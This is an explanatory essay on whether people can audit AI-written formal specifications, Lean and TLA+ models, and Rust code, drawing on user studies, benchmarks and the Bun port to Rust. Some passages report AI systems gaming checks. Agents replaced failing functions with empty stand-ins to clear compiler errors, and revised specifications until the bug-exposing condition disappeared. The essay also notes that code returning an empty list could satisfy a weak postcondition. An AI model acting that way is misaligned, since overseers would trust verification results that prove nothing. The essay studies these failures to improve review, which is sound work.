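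In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists who had learned Z. According to a summary by Siu and colleagues, these experts did not always reason logically about the specifications and often fell back on habits from ordinary language. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because both used the same terms, even where the rule didn't apply. When a specification described real-world things, they reasoned from what they knew about those things instead of from the text. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

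Well-chosen names can mislead reviewers. A postcondition that contains the word `Ordered` is pleasant to read, but a reviewer may rely on the word's usual meaning without looking up how the project defines it. The file in the previous section that redefined `IsGreatest` was deceptive for this reason.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in a study presented as a reply to Vinter's pessimism, obtained better results from students in a course on specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols and 79% of the time about logical implications, but only 63% of the time about incomplete operations. They were weakest at seeing what a specification leaves open, a skill that a reviewer needs more than recognising notation.

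None of this shows that specifications are harder to read than code. Colin Snook and Rachel Harrison (2004) compared the two directly in *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a Z Specification and its Implementation in Java*, and found little difference. This contradicts the common belief that mathematical notation is especially hard to read, but it also weakens the hope that specifications are inherently easier to understand than code. If people understand both about equally well, reading the specification helps a reviewer mainly when it is much shorter than the code.

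### Programmers judge AI-written assertions

The experiment closest to a reviewer's situation today is in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, July 2026). In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged postconditions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for 26 small functions. Each postcondition was a Python assertion, a line that stops the program with an error if its condition is false. For each assertion, participants saw the function and a description of what it should do, and they could assume that the function was correct. Each participant judged ten assertions, five correct and five incorrect.

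An assertion counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct result. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when their judgement was right than when it was wrong. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one.

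They did worst on the assertion for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, sorted and without repetition. With the names shortened, it looks like this:

```
assert ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result. The assertion fails on some correct results, although it seems to require just the numbers from `a` that also occur in `b`, each exactly once. `ret.count(v) == 1` counts how often a number occurs in the result, and the loop still goes through every copy in `a`. If `a` is 1, 1, 2 and `b` is 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1, but the expression on the right collects both copies of 1 from `a`, so the assertion fails. Only 10% of people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function accepted it.

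The assertion is too strict, and a wrong result can also satisfy it. If the function returns an empty list, no number occurs in the result once, so the expression on the right is empty too and the assertion holds. For the input above, the empty list is the only result that satisfies it. If a person has already written correct code, the failed proof will expose the error in the assertion. But an AI system that has to write code to fit this postcondition could write a function that returns an empty list for every input, and the proof would succeed.

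The results varied by function. For one function, participants rejected the incorrect assertion 82% of the time but accepted the correct one only 18% of the time. On average, however, they accepted about 62% of the assertions, when only half were correct.

By a rough calculation, reviewers like these would improve a batch of AI-written specifications only a little. In the *SWE-Proof* trial from the first section, 56% of the specifications written by Claude Opus 4.8 passed an audit. If 56 of 100 specifications are right and reviewers perform as they did in the review experiment, they would approve 41 of the right ones and 22 of the wrong ones. About 35% of the approved specifications would then be wrong, compared with 44% before the review. The calculation combines two studies with different tasks, so it shouldn't count as a forecast.

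Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted participants' accuracy. Some of the assertions came with English explanations, but these didn't raise accuracy either, which casts doubt on the idea that AI systems can simply translate specifications for their readers.

The programmers also rated how completely each assertion captured what the function does, which is the study's closest measure of whether people can recognize a weak specification. An example of a weak assertion is one that only requires two numbers to be close together whenever the function returns "yes", because a function that always returns "no" satisfies it. The researchers compared the ratings with an earlier measurement of how many deliberately faulty versions of the function each assertion catches. The correlation was statistically significant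 but only 0.18. The researchers conclude that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but the correlation is far too weak to rely on in a review, where someone has to spot the individual specification that lets a serious fault through.

In a second study, ten programmers thought aloud while each judged five assertions. They usually matched the parts of the assertion to the parts of the description and looked for any left over. This works well when a requirement is missing, as when an assertion about three whole numbers didn't check that they were whole. It is unreliable when every part is present but means something slightly different, as in the example with the two lists. The programmers also looked for inputs on which an assertion would fail, but mostly after they already suspected a mistake. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

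These ten people answered correctly in 39 of 50 cases, a better rate than in the survey, although the researchers had picked three of the five functions because their survey results were lopsided. Talking through their reasoning may have helped by slowing them down. Ten volunteers who agreed to think aloud may also have been more careful than most.

Two other experiments from 2026 are related, but neither tests how well people understand formal specifications. In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) found that crowdworkers did better on 8 of 10 questions about C code when it came with verified facts written as plain-English comments, but the workers read no formal contracts and were shown no false facts. The available study of Dafny is about writing specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes seven master's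 students who wrote them with and without an AI tool. A brief search found no experiment in which developers judged contracts in Dafny, Verus or Lean, whether written by people or by AI.

### From puzzles to contracts at work

Without such an experiment, we have to rely on the other experiments, whose results don't all apply equally well. The error rates for temporal logic don't apply to Dafny. A Dafny contract normally relates what is true before a call to what is true after it, so it has no "until" to misunderstand or "always" to forget. Developers who use Dafny every day should also make fewer mistakes about its symbols than volunteers who have only had a tutorial.

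Professional developers probably fill gaps in specifications too. The students who supplied a missing "always" and the computer scientists who reasoned from their knowledge of the world both read what they expected the specification to contain. A developer reading the weak sorting specification may likewise supply the missing line from memory, because they know that sorting a list keeps its elements. Knowing the application well should be a professional's main advantage, but it could make this mistake more likely.

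Python programmers reading Python assertions also had no new language to learn, yet they missed half of the incorrect ones. Unfamiliar notation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the poor results in the other experiments. However, the programmers received a small gift card whatever they answered, spent a little over two minutes on each case and faced no consequences for mistakes. A developer responsible for a payment system might do better, because they can take an hour, run the code and ask a colleague.

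She also sees a smaller share of bad specifications. About half of those in the experiments were bad, while in a mature project perhaps two in a hundred are. If she were as accurate as the Python programmers, she would catch one of those two and wrongly send back about 26 of the 98 good ones. After a few weeks of false alarms, she would have good reason to object less often, and her colleagues would have good reason to ignore her objections. Better accuracy on good specifications would reduce the false alarms, but if she achieved it simply by approving more, she would miss even more of the bad ones.

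The largest gap in the evidence is on whether people notice specifications that are too weak and so accept wrong results. Kaufman and Murali tested whether developers notice a postcondition that rejects right results, which a failed proof would often expose anyway. The evidence on weak specifications consists of people judging plans in an invented game and a faint correlation between ratings and caught bugs. An experiment could test this much more directly by showing working developers the sorting function's contract without its `multiset` line, not telling them that anything is wrong, and counting how many say that the requirement is missing.

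## What goes wrong in specifications that AI writes?

A missing line, like the `multiset` one, is only one of the faults an audit has to catch. A specification is faithful if it allows exactly what the requirement allows, and an AI system can miss this in either direction. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the possibilities with a search function. The function receives a sorted list and a number, and has to return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or -1 if the number isn't there. Here are four faulty specifications of it:

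| What the specification requires | Case it gets wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The list is strictly increasing | Excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Code that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| The list has the stated length | Admits the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | Correct code that relies on the sorting fails |
| The result is a position that holds the number | Forbids the answer -1 when 24 isn't in the list | Correct code fails |
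| The result is any position that holds the number, or -1 if there is none | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Code that returns the wrong position can pass |

Only the faults that make correct code fail will show up as failed proofs. A reader has to find the others herself. The demand for a strictly increasing list is at least visible, as a `<` where there should be a `<=`. The specification that accepts any matching position contains no wrong symbol. It lacks a line, which in Dafny would be:

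```
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < pos ==> arr[i] != k
```

A specification for finding the first occurrence of `k` in a list should require that `k` doesn't occur before the returned position. If that requirement is missing, a reader won't notice by checking each line. She has to think of a list that contains `k` twice and ask which positions the specification would accept.

Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents write Verus specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's for 51.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only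 valid inputs and right outputs. So for almost a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted every valid input and right output tested, but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output.

The agent had usually understood the problem. The researchers looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, all with a single right answer for each input. When asked for a Python program instead, it solved 153 of them. A program only has to produce the right answer, whereas a specification also has to exclude every wrong one.

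The researchers then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, all of which compiled. It approved 49 of them (26%). The model did better than the Python programmers in the previous section, who accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, but the tasks were different, and a model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes.

### A false claim that Lean accepts

Assumptions can be at fault as well as postconditions. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, studied AI systems that translate mathematical reasoning from ordinary language into Lean. One of their examples starts from 3ˣ = 5 and concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 45. This is correct, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. To find out whether translators preserve mistakes, the researchers used an editing program that changed 45 to 51. Kimina, a small AI model trained for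 such translations, then produced a statement that looks like this in simplified notation:

```
(x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The first bracket declares that `x` is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), the second assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the conclusion follows the last colon. But 3ˣ can then only be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and a proof would succeed with any number in place of 51. When the answer was still 45, Kimina had declared `x` a real number, written `ℝ`. With that type, some `x` between 1 and 2 satisfies the assumption, and the claim about 51 is false.

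The fault is one letter in a type annotation. A reader can easily miss it, because a natural number is an ordinary thing for `x` to be and each part of the statement looks sensible by itself. The axiom report doesn't help either, since the proof needs no unusual axiom. Asking for one value of `x` that satisfies the assumption would help.

In a program, the contradictory parts may be much further apart. Suppose a precondition requires an account number of at least 10,000,000, while a definition in another file gives account numbers a type with a maximum of 65,535. Any code would then satisfy the contract, and a reader would have to open both files to see why.

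### Mistakes mended and mistakes copied

Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for cases where a translator turns a false statement into a true one. The term fits Kimina's translation only loosely, because Kimina left the 51 in place and the type it used happened to make the claim true. To measure how common silent correction is, the researchers took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 altered each step to make it false, and a panel of AI judges considered 97.8% of the alterations successful. Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations.

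Four of the eight were small models trained specifically for translation, and all four often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, generally did this most. The other four were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did it much less. The researchers suspect the cause is that specialised translators are trained to produce Lean statements that can be proved. The test gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translations, because it can't detect when a true statement is translated into a different true statement.

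When an AI system silently corrects a mistake in the requirements, the change is hard to catch because the specification may look fine on its own. Suppose a manager writes that customers with a voucher pay 110% of the price, and the AI system specifies 90%. The reviewer has to compare the specification with the manager's sentence, and since she also knows what vouchers are for, she may correct the sentence in her head without noticing. The AI system's guess is probably right, but it should still have asked the manager, because the 110% might have been meant for a different group of customers.

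An AI system that sees the code as well as the requirement can copy an error from the code into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. Three AI models received the requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

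Given a wrong program, each model wrote a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful only about a quarter of the time. This probably understates what the models can do, because the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning and couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been good. A rarer but more worrying failure is that the wrong program passes verification, which happened in 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%). In 74 of these the specification was merely too weak, but in the other 111 it copied the program's wrong behaviour. GPT-5.5 accounted for only 33 of the 185, and its specification copied the wrong behaviour in 27 of them.

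One of the correct programs counts the cells in a shape that starts as a single cell and grows at each stage by all the cells that share a side with it. The program returns `2*n*(n-1)+1`. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C accepted it. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the count stage by stage, which is closer to what the task describes, but the prover couldn't complete the proof. The copied formula is correct, but if the programmer had typed `n+1` instead of `n-1`, a copied postcondition would have contained the same mistake and the proof would still have succeeded.

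A reader can spot this kind of specification because it repeats the code. To check it, she then has to work out a small case from the requirement. For example, the shape has five cells at the second stage, and the formula gives 5, but the mistyped version would give 13.

Letting an AI system revise its specification after each failed proof doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that up to three rounds of revision helped all three models when the code was correct. When the code was wrong, GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. A proof should fail when the code is wrong, and a system that keeps revising the specification may remove the condition that exposed the bug.

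### Definitions that are somewhere else

Some faults are invisible to a reader who doesn't know the library behind the specification. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. One statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks like a word-for-word copy, but Lean's library Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition and doesn't contain the identity. It was implicit in the textbook that the matrices have inverses, and the translation needed to state this. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10 for faithfulness.

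In another of the agent's translations, an unused name was a clue to the error. The original condition requires that a certain function turn every loop in a region of the plane into a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version names the first loop but never mentions it again. It requires only that some shrinkable loop exists, which is always true, so the condition excludes nothing. Unused names like this are worth looking for in any specification.

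The agent in these examples was GPT-5.2 with search tools and access to Lean's error messages. Its Lean versions compiled for 87.2% of the textbook statements, but two AI judges accepted them as faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all 67 versions that compiled but were rejected. They confirmed errors in 54, or 24% of all the textbook statements, and considered the other 13 faithful.

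Error messages caused much of the gap. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. With error messages as the only tool, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76. The messages still helped overall, because the number of accepted statements rose from 45 to 127. But an agent can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. When agents saw error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of results from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take longer, so long runs may not cause the errors, but a reviewer could still use run length to decide what to check first.

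Newer models do far better on this test. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the set. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts. A further AI review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. These results need some caution because Opus 5.5 took part in the review, nobody checked the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

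Even so, an error rate of 24% is clearly out of date for textbook mathematics. It may still hold for programs, which normally come with their own definitions. Checking formal text against its original can be slow even for specialists. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months marking where formal versions of textbook passages match or depart from the originals. That time included supplying the context each mathematical object needed.

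### The right description of the wrong system

Many systems are too complicated for a proof about the code itself, so engineers write a formal model of the system and check that instead. The usual language for systems with many interacting machines is TLA+, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them. A program named TLC searches those states for one that breaks a rule. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written TLA+, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies that use the language. If the model differs from the code, TLC's result can be correct for the model but not apply to the code.

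SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* describes how the benchmark's developers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several machines. Etcd keeps the copies consistent using a published method called Raft. Claude's specification passed the syntax checks and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with how etcd's code works.

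Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers coordinate, had similar problems. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each one keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The formal model added each new vote without removing the old one, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. It also blocked any message from a later election round than the receiving server's own. A real server moves its round counter forward and then accepts the message, which happens in every election. Extra states mostly lead to false alarms, but missing states are worse because TLC can't find a bug in a state that the formal model never reaches.

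A reader who sees only the TLA+ text cannot notice either error. Keeping every vote is a standard textbook pattern, and there is nothing wrong with the formula. She would have to know or look up what ZooKeeper does when a server sends a second vote.

The benchmark compares formal models with recordings of the real systems, step by step. In a rerun with recent AI models on eleven systems, SIGOPS reports nearly perfect scores for syntax, but averages of about 46% for conformity with the recorded behaviour and 41% for the required invariants. The AI models had little trouble with simple locks but a lot with distributed databases. They weren't working as agents in these tests. The developers say that coding agents such as Claude Code are already strong at this work, and that their own agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformity and invariants. Even full marks cover only what the recordings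 contain. In one run, the recording never included a particular lock operation, so the benchmark couldn't test that part.

Tools such as Verus and Lean can avoid much of this problem because the proof is about the code itself. But that code runs on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) put a verified version of the compression library zlib through 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, so reading the zlib specification would not have revealed it.

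### Properties that are true by definition

Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+ to companies, thinks most AI-written specifications have a simpler problem. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), he says they check almost nothing, and that forecasts such as Kleppmann's don't account for this. About 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", which he takes as a sign that beginners are using AI to write them.

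His main example is a security project with rules about importing data. The specification defines an import as allowed if the data is signed or the policy permits unsigned data. It then lists two statements for the tool to check, that unsigned data can't be imported when the policy forbids it and that signed data can be. Both follow directly from the definition, so they hold whatever the rest of the system does. At most, they would catch a typing error in the definition. The file didn't compile, so evidently nobody had run it.

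If the definition and the property are next to each other, a reader can see this fault by asking what would have to go wrong for the check to fail. It is harder to tell which property is missing. Wayne wants properties that fail because two processes interfere with each other, or because a mistake causes damage several steps later. He and a client also tried to get Claude to write a property about what must eventually happen, as opposed to what must never happen, and it couldn't.

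This is an expert's impression, not a count, and Wayne qualifies it. He mentions an AI-assisted specification with a much more demanding property, that a read never returns stale data. But its author was already an expert, and the system had a full specification in another language. Wayne also warned in March that his article might be "laughably obsolete by June".

At least one specification written by AI has exposed a real bug. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a tool received recordings of a small program that uses etcd, but no properties to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the specification and chose an invariant, and the search found a sequence of steps that broke the invariant. The sequence matched an unfixed bug that somebody had reported after the model's training ended, so the model can't have remembered the report. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, makes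 a broader claim for formal methods. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company's account of its own work, says that verification exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked, as well as ways to make the system faster.

Wayne could accept all of this. A poor specification can still reveal a bug, because one good property is enough and a programmer can confirm the bug by reproducing it in the real system. If the property is wrong, she has only wasted some time. Approving code is different, because she then relies on the checker finding no errors, and it would also find none if the specification were full of empty properties.

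Anthropic's experiments suggest that choosing which property to check is the harder part for AI systems too. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to prove the code correct, using informal arguments that no proof checker examined. It found eight when it had to infer the invariant from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. Supplying the invariant also improved ordinary code review by an AI agent, from 11 bugs to 20. Some of the newer models recognised many of the older bugs from training, which may have raised the scores, but memory alone can't easily explain why the same model did much better when given the invariant.

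## Can developers audit code through Rust's types?

Most software has no formal specification, but every Rust program contains types, which are statements the compiler checks. They need no separate proof, and unlike comments they can't go out of date. Their main purpose is to prevent memory errors, such as reading data after the program has released the memory that held it. *A Grounded Conceptual Model for Ownership Types in Rust* (Crichton, Gray and Krishnamurthi, 2023) reports that by 2022, Google's Android team had found no memory vulnerabilities in 1.5 million lines of Rust. A reviewer who can rely on the types to prevent these errors has more time to check for other problems.

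### Who may use a value, and for how long

Many languages avoid these errors with a garbage collector, which looks for unneeded memory while the program runs. Rust instead has rules that a part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces before the program runs. Crichton (2020), in *The Usability of Ownership*, reduces them to three. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. A reference, which borrows a value without owning it, cannot outlive the owner. A value can have either one mutable reference, which may change it, or any number of references that may only read it.

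Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first number in a list and then appends another number. If the list no longer fits in its place in memory, the program moves it and frees the old memory, which the reference still points to. Reading through that reference is undefined behaviour, meaning the language guarantees nothing about what happens next. A C++ compiler accepts such code, but Rust's compiler rejects it because Rust doesn't allow the mutable reference needed for appending while a read-only reference is still in use.

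A lifetime is the part of a program during which a reference is valid. Inside a function the compiler works lifetimes out by itself, but programmers often have to write them in the signature. A common teaching example takes two pieces of text and returns the longer one:

```
fn longest<'a>(x: &'a str, y: &'a str) -> &'a str {
    if x.len() > y.len() { x } else { y }
}
```

Here `'a` is the name of a lifetime, and `&'a str` is a reference to text that stays valid for that long. Because both inputs and the result have the same lifetime, a caller can use the result only while both inputs are still valid. This caller breaks the rule:

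```
let first = String::from("approved");
let result;
{
    let second = String::from("denied");
    result = longest(&first, &second);
}
println!("{}", result);
```

The program frees `second` at the inner closing brace, so the compiler rejects the attempt to print `result` afterwards. Printing it would be harmless, because the result would be "approved", which still exists at that point. But the compiler checks callers against the signature of `longest` alone, and the signature allows the result to come from either input. The compiler checks the function's body separately, and would reject a body that returned a reference to text created inside the function, because the function frees that text when it ends.

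If somebody types `<` instead of `>`, the function returns the shorter text and still compiles. So does a body that always returns `x`, or one that ignores both inputs and returns the fixed text "hello". As a description of what the function should do, the signature is a weak specification, and ordinary Rust types have no convenient way to add the missing requirement. (Verus, which adds postconditions to Rust, does.)

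The signature still gives a reader some information that the name does not. If only `x` and the result had the lifetime `'a`, the compiler would reject a body that returned `y`. Likewise, if a function takes a customer record and a log and returns a reference with the record's lifetime, the reader knows the result doesn't point into the log.

Signatures can also contain trait bounds. A trait is a set of operations, and the bound `T: Display` lets a function accept any type `T` whose values can be turned into text. One of the functions that Crichton and colleagues studied adds such a value to a list. A correct version looks like this:

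```
fn add_displayable<'a, T>(list: &mut Vec<Box<dyn Display + 'a>>, item: T)
where
    T: Display + 'a,
{
    list.push(Box::new(item));
}
```

The function only adds `item` to the end of `list`, but its signature is much harder to read than the single line of code in its body. The list can hold values of different types, because `Box<dyn Display>` hides everything about a value except that it can be turned into text. The two occurrences of `+ 'a` require that anything the new value refers to stays valid for as long as the list needs it. Without them, somebody could add a reference to a string, free the string and then read the list.

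### Code that the compiler takes on trust

The borrow checker also rejects some programs that are safe. Crichton's example creates mutable references to the first and second numbers in a list. The references can't interfere with each other, but the compiler doesn't distinguish positions in a list, so it treats them as if they might point to the same number. For cases like this, and for calling libraries in other languages, programmers can mark code as `unsafe`. In that code, they can follow raw pointers, which have no lifetime, and call functions whose safety the compiler doesn't check. Crichton describes unsafe code as a separate sub-language that programmers have to learn.

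Unsafe code is common in Rust. *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (Ferdowsi, 2023), a review of research on Rust, cites a 2020 count in which 29% of public Rust libraries contained explicit unsafe blocks. Among the most popular libraries, which accounted for 90% of downloads, the figure was 52.5%. Programmers usually put these blocks inside functions that safe code can call. The Rust project calls such a function sound if no safe code that uses it can cause undefined behaviour. To check that a function is sound, a reviewer therefore has to consider every call that safe code could make, not just the calls in the program under review.

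Reading only the lines marked `unsafe` isn't enough either. A list type might store its own length and use an unsafe block to fetch items without checking the position. If a safe function in the same file sets the length too high, the unsafe block reads memory outside the list, even though the mistake is in the safe function. A 2024 reader comment on LWN, a Linux news site, describes a subtler case, in which a library function returned a reference where the code needed a raw pointer, and nothing in the code showed this.

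### What 36 learners got wrong

Crichton and colleagues recruited 36 people who had finished reading *The Rust Programming Language*, the standard textbook. They built eight short functions from common questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, all of which the compiler rejects. Each participant worked on three of them, with up to 15 minutes for each:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Predict why the compiler rejects the function | 64% |
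| Write a call that would cause a memory error if the compiler accepted the function, or recognise that none exists | 31% |
| Explain that answer | 15% |
| Repair the function | 46% |
| Explain the repair | 31% |

The figures for explanations come from fewer answers because many participants in the first half of the study overlooked the request for an explanation. Participants had the most trouble with functions that needed lifetimes in their signatures. They predicted the compiler error 10% and 38% of the time on the two functions of this kind, compared with 78% on the other six.

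Many participants knew Rust's rules but not what the rules prevent. One function returned a reference to text that no longer existed. Five of 15 people thought calling it would cause a memory error, although the error occurs only when the program uses the result. Another function reversed a list by swapping numbers from both ends, which is safe because the two positions are never the same. Only three of 15 recognised this.

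Two people tried to fix that reversing function by copying the list and swapping numbers between the original and the copy. Their version satisfies the borrow checker but leaves the second half of the list unchanged, so it turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 3, 3, 4. For `add_displayable`, 12 of 16 people added the bound `'static`, as the compiler's error message suggests. The function then compiles, but it cannot accept a value containing a reference that is valid for only part of the program. Only one person found the more flexible signature shown above.

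Better teaching helped a little. Crichton and colleagues rewrote the textbook's chapter on ownership, with diagrams of what the borrow checker permits. Among 342 readers, the average score on a multiple-choice version of the test rose from 48% to 57%.

The largest experiment in Ferdowsi's review involved 428 students who had attended two weeks of Rust lectures. Half of the assignment required data that several parts of a program share and change. One group used ordinary Rust types, and the other also had a garbage-collected type that relaxed the ownership rules. The second group took about a third as long and was about 2.4 times as likely to finish. The groups didn't differ significantly on the part that involved only simple ownership, so the difficulty came from designing shared data to fit the rules.

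Experience doesn't remove every problem. Ferdowsi also describes a study of established Rust projects, which found that misunderstood lifetimes were a common cause of bugs that leave a program waiting forever. In Rust, a lock on shared data is often held until the lifetime of a particular value ends. A programmer who expects the lock to be released earlier can write code that waits for a lock it already holds. The code still compiles because hanging doesn't break Rust's memory rules.

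### Reading is a different job

These studies measured how well people learn, write and repair Rust, so their results are a poor guide to how well people review it. When someone reviews AI-written code, an AI agent has already made the program compile, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict or fix compiler errors. The students who struggled to design shared data might have had little trouble following a finished design.

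Two of the tasks do carry over to auditing. To judge unsafe code, a reviewer must think of a call that would cause a memory error, and participants managed this in only 31% of cases, even on functions of a few lines. She must also notice when a repair makes the code compile but changes what the function does, as with the half-reversed list. An AI agent working through compiler errors could easily produce such repairs, and the reviewer won't see the error message that prompted them.

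There is some evidence that types simpler than Rust's help people read code. In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (2014), Stefan Hanenberg and colleagues compared programmers using Java, where the compiler checks types, with programmers using Groovy without declared types. Types helped people understand undocumented code and fix type errors, but didn't help them fix errors in the program's logic. Java's types don't include lifetimes, so the benefit may not extend to a signature like that of `add_displayable`. The result for logic errors probably does apply to Rust, because its compiler accepts the wrong version of `longest` as well as the correct one.

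Defenders of Rust can accept all this and still argue that types make reviewing easier. In a language without automatic memory management, a reviewer has to check where the program frees each piece of memory, whether it does so exactly once, and whether anything still refers to that memory afterwards. In safe Rust the compiler checks most of this, provided that the unsafe code underneath is sound. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the borrow checker to benefit, just as she doesn't have to understand a proof that Lean has accepted. She can then concentrate on the program's logic and on the unsafe code.

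This works best when the unsafe code is short and isolated and the signatures are simple. It works less well with generic code, because a trait bound may leave the important decision to another file. Suppose a billing program contains this function:

```
fn latest<T: Ord>(items: &[T]) -> Option<&T> {
    items.iter().max()
}
```

The bound `Ord` means that values of type `T` have an order. The function returns the greatest value in the list, or nothing if the list is empty. Which invoice counts as "latest" depends on how the invoice type defines its order. If that definition compares amounts instead of dates, the function returns the most expensive invoice. The types are all correct, so the reviewer will find the mistake only if she looks up the definition, as with the redefined `IsGreatest` in Lean.

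### A million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun to Rust in May 2026 tested this division of labour on a large program. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers free memory themselves, and had a long history of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 agents at a time, running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated it in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

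Before the translation, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules with Claude. Other agents then proposed a Rust lifetime for every field in Bun's data structures, and he read through the result. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes one of the rules, which forbids the agents to use raw pointers just to silence the borrow checker. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed their instructions.

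At least two other Claude agents reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked whether the agents were catching differences from the Zig version, and he read a lot of the code himself, with the two versions side by side. But the port added more than a million lines, or about 92,000 a day over 11 days, so no one person could have read it all. michaellady (2026) reports in *Lessons learned*, an outside analysis compiled with AI agents, that no human reviewer formally approved the port before Sumner merged it on 14 May.

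The AI reviewers caught a bug that the compiler had missed. Bun asks a C library to close a connection to another program, and the library finishes closing it a moment later. In the new Rust code, the connection's owner went out of scope immediately, so Rust freed memory that the library still needed. The library's final step would then have freed it a second time. The code looked tidy, and it compiled because Rust's rules don't cover what a C library does with a pointer. To find the bug, a reader had to know that the library closes connections with a delay.

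Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but not in the Rust one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Shortened, one of them looks like this:

```
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list of files to reload and checks the resulting position. Zig always runs the call inside the assertion, but Rust removes `debug_assert!` from the version that users get, along with the call inside it. Automatic reloading worked in the developers' own test version but failed for some users. The types are correct in both languages. Reading the two versions side by side is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, because the lines match.

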